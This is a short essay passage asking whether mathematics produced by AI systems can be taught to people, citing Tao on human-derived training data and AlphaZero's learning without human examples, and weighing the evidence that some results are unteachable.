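Today's mathematical AI has also learned from human mathematics. Tao points out that its training data includes theories that people spent centuries making clear and teachable. So unsurprisingly, its proofs often rearrange ideas that people already have. A system that built its own mathematics from scratch might use concepts that were much harder to translate. AlphaZero learned without human examples, but only within the small domain of board games that humans had invented.

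The record is also weak evidence that some results can't be taught, since a proof that baffles people today may only need more time or a better teacher. If a mind much stronger than ours spent years trying to explain a result to the best mathematicians alive, and they still could not answer a single new question about it, that would be strong evidence that the result was unteachable. Nobody has yet been able to try this.
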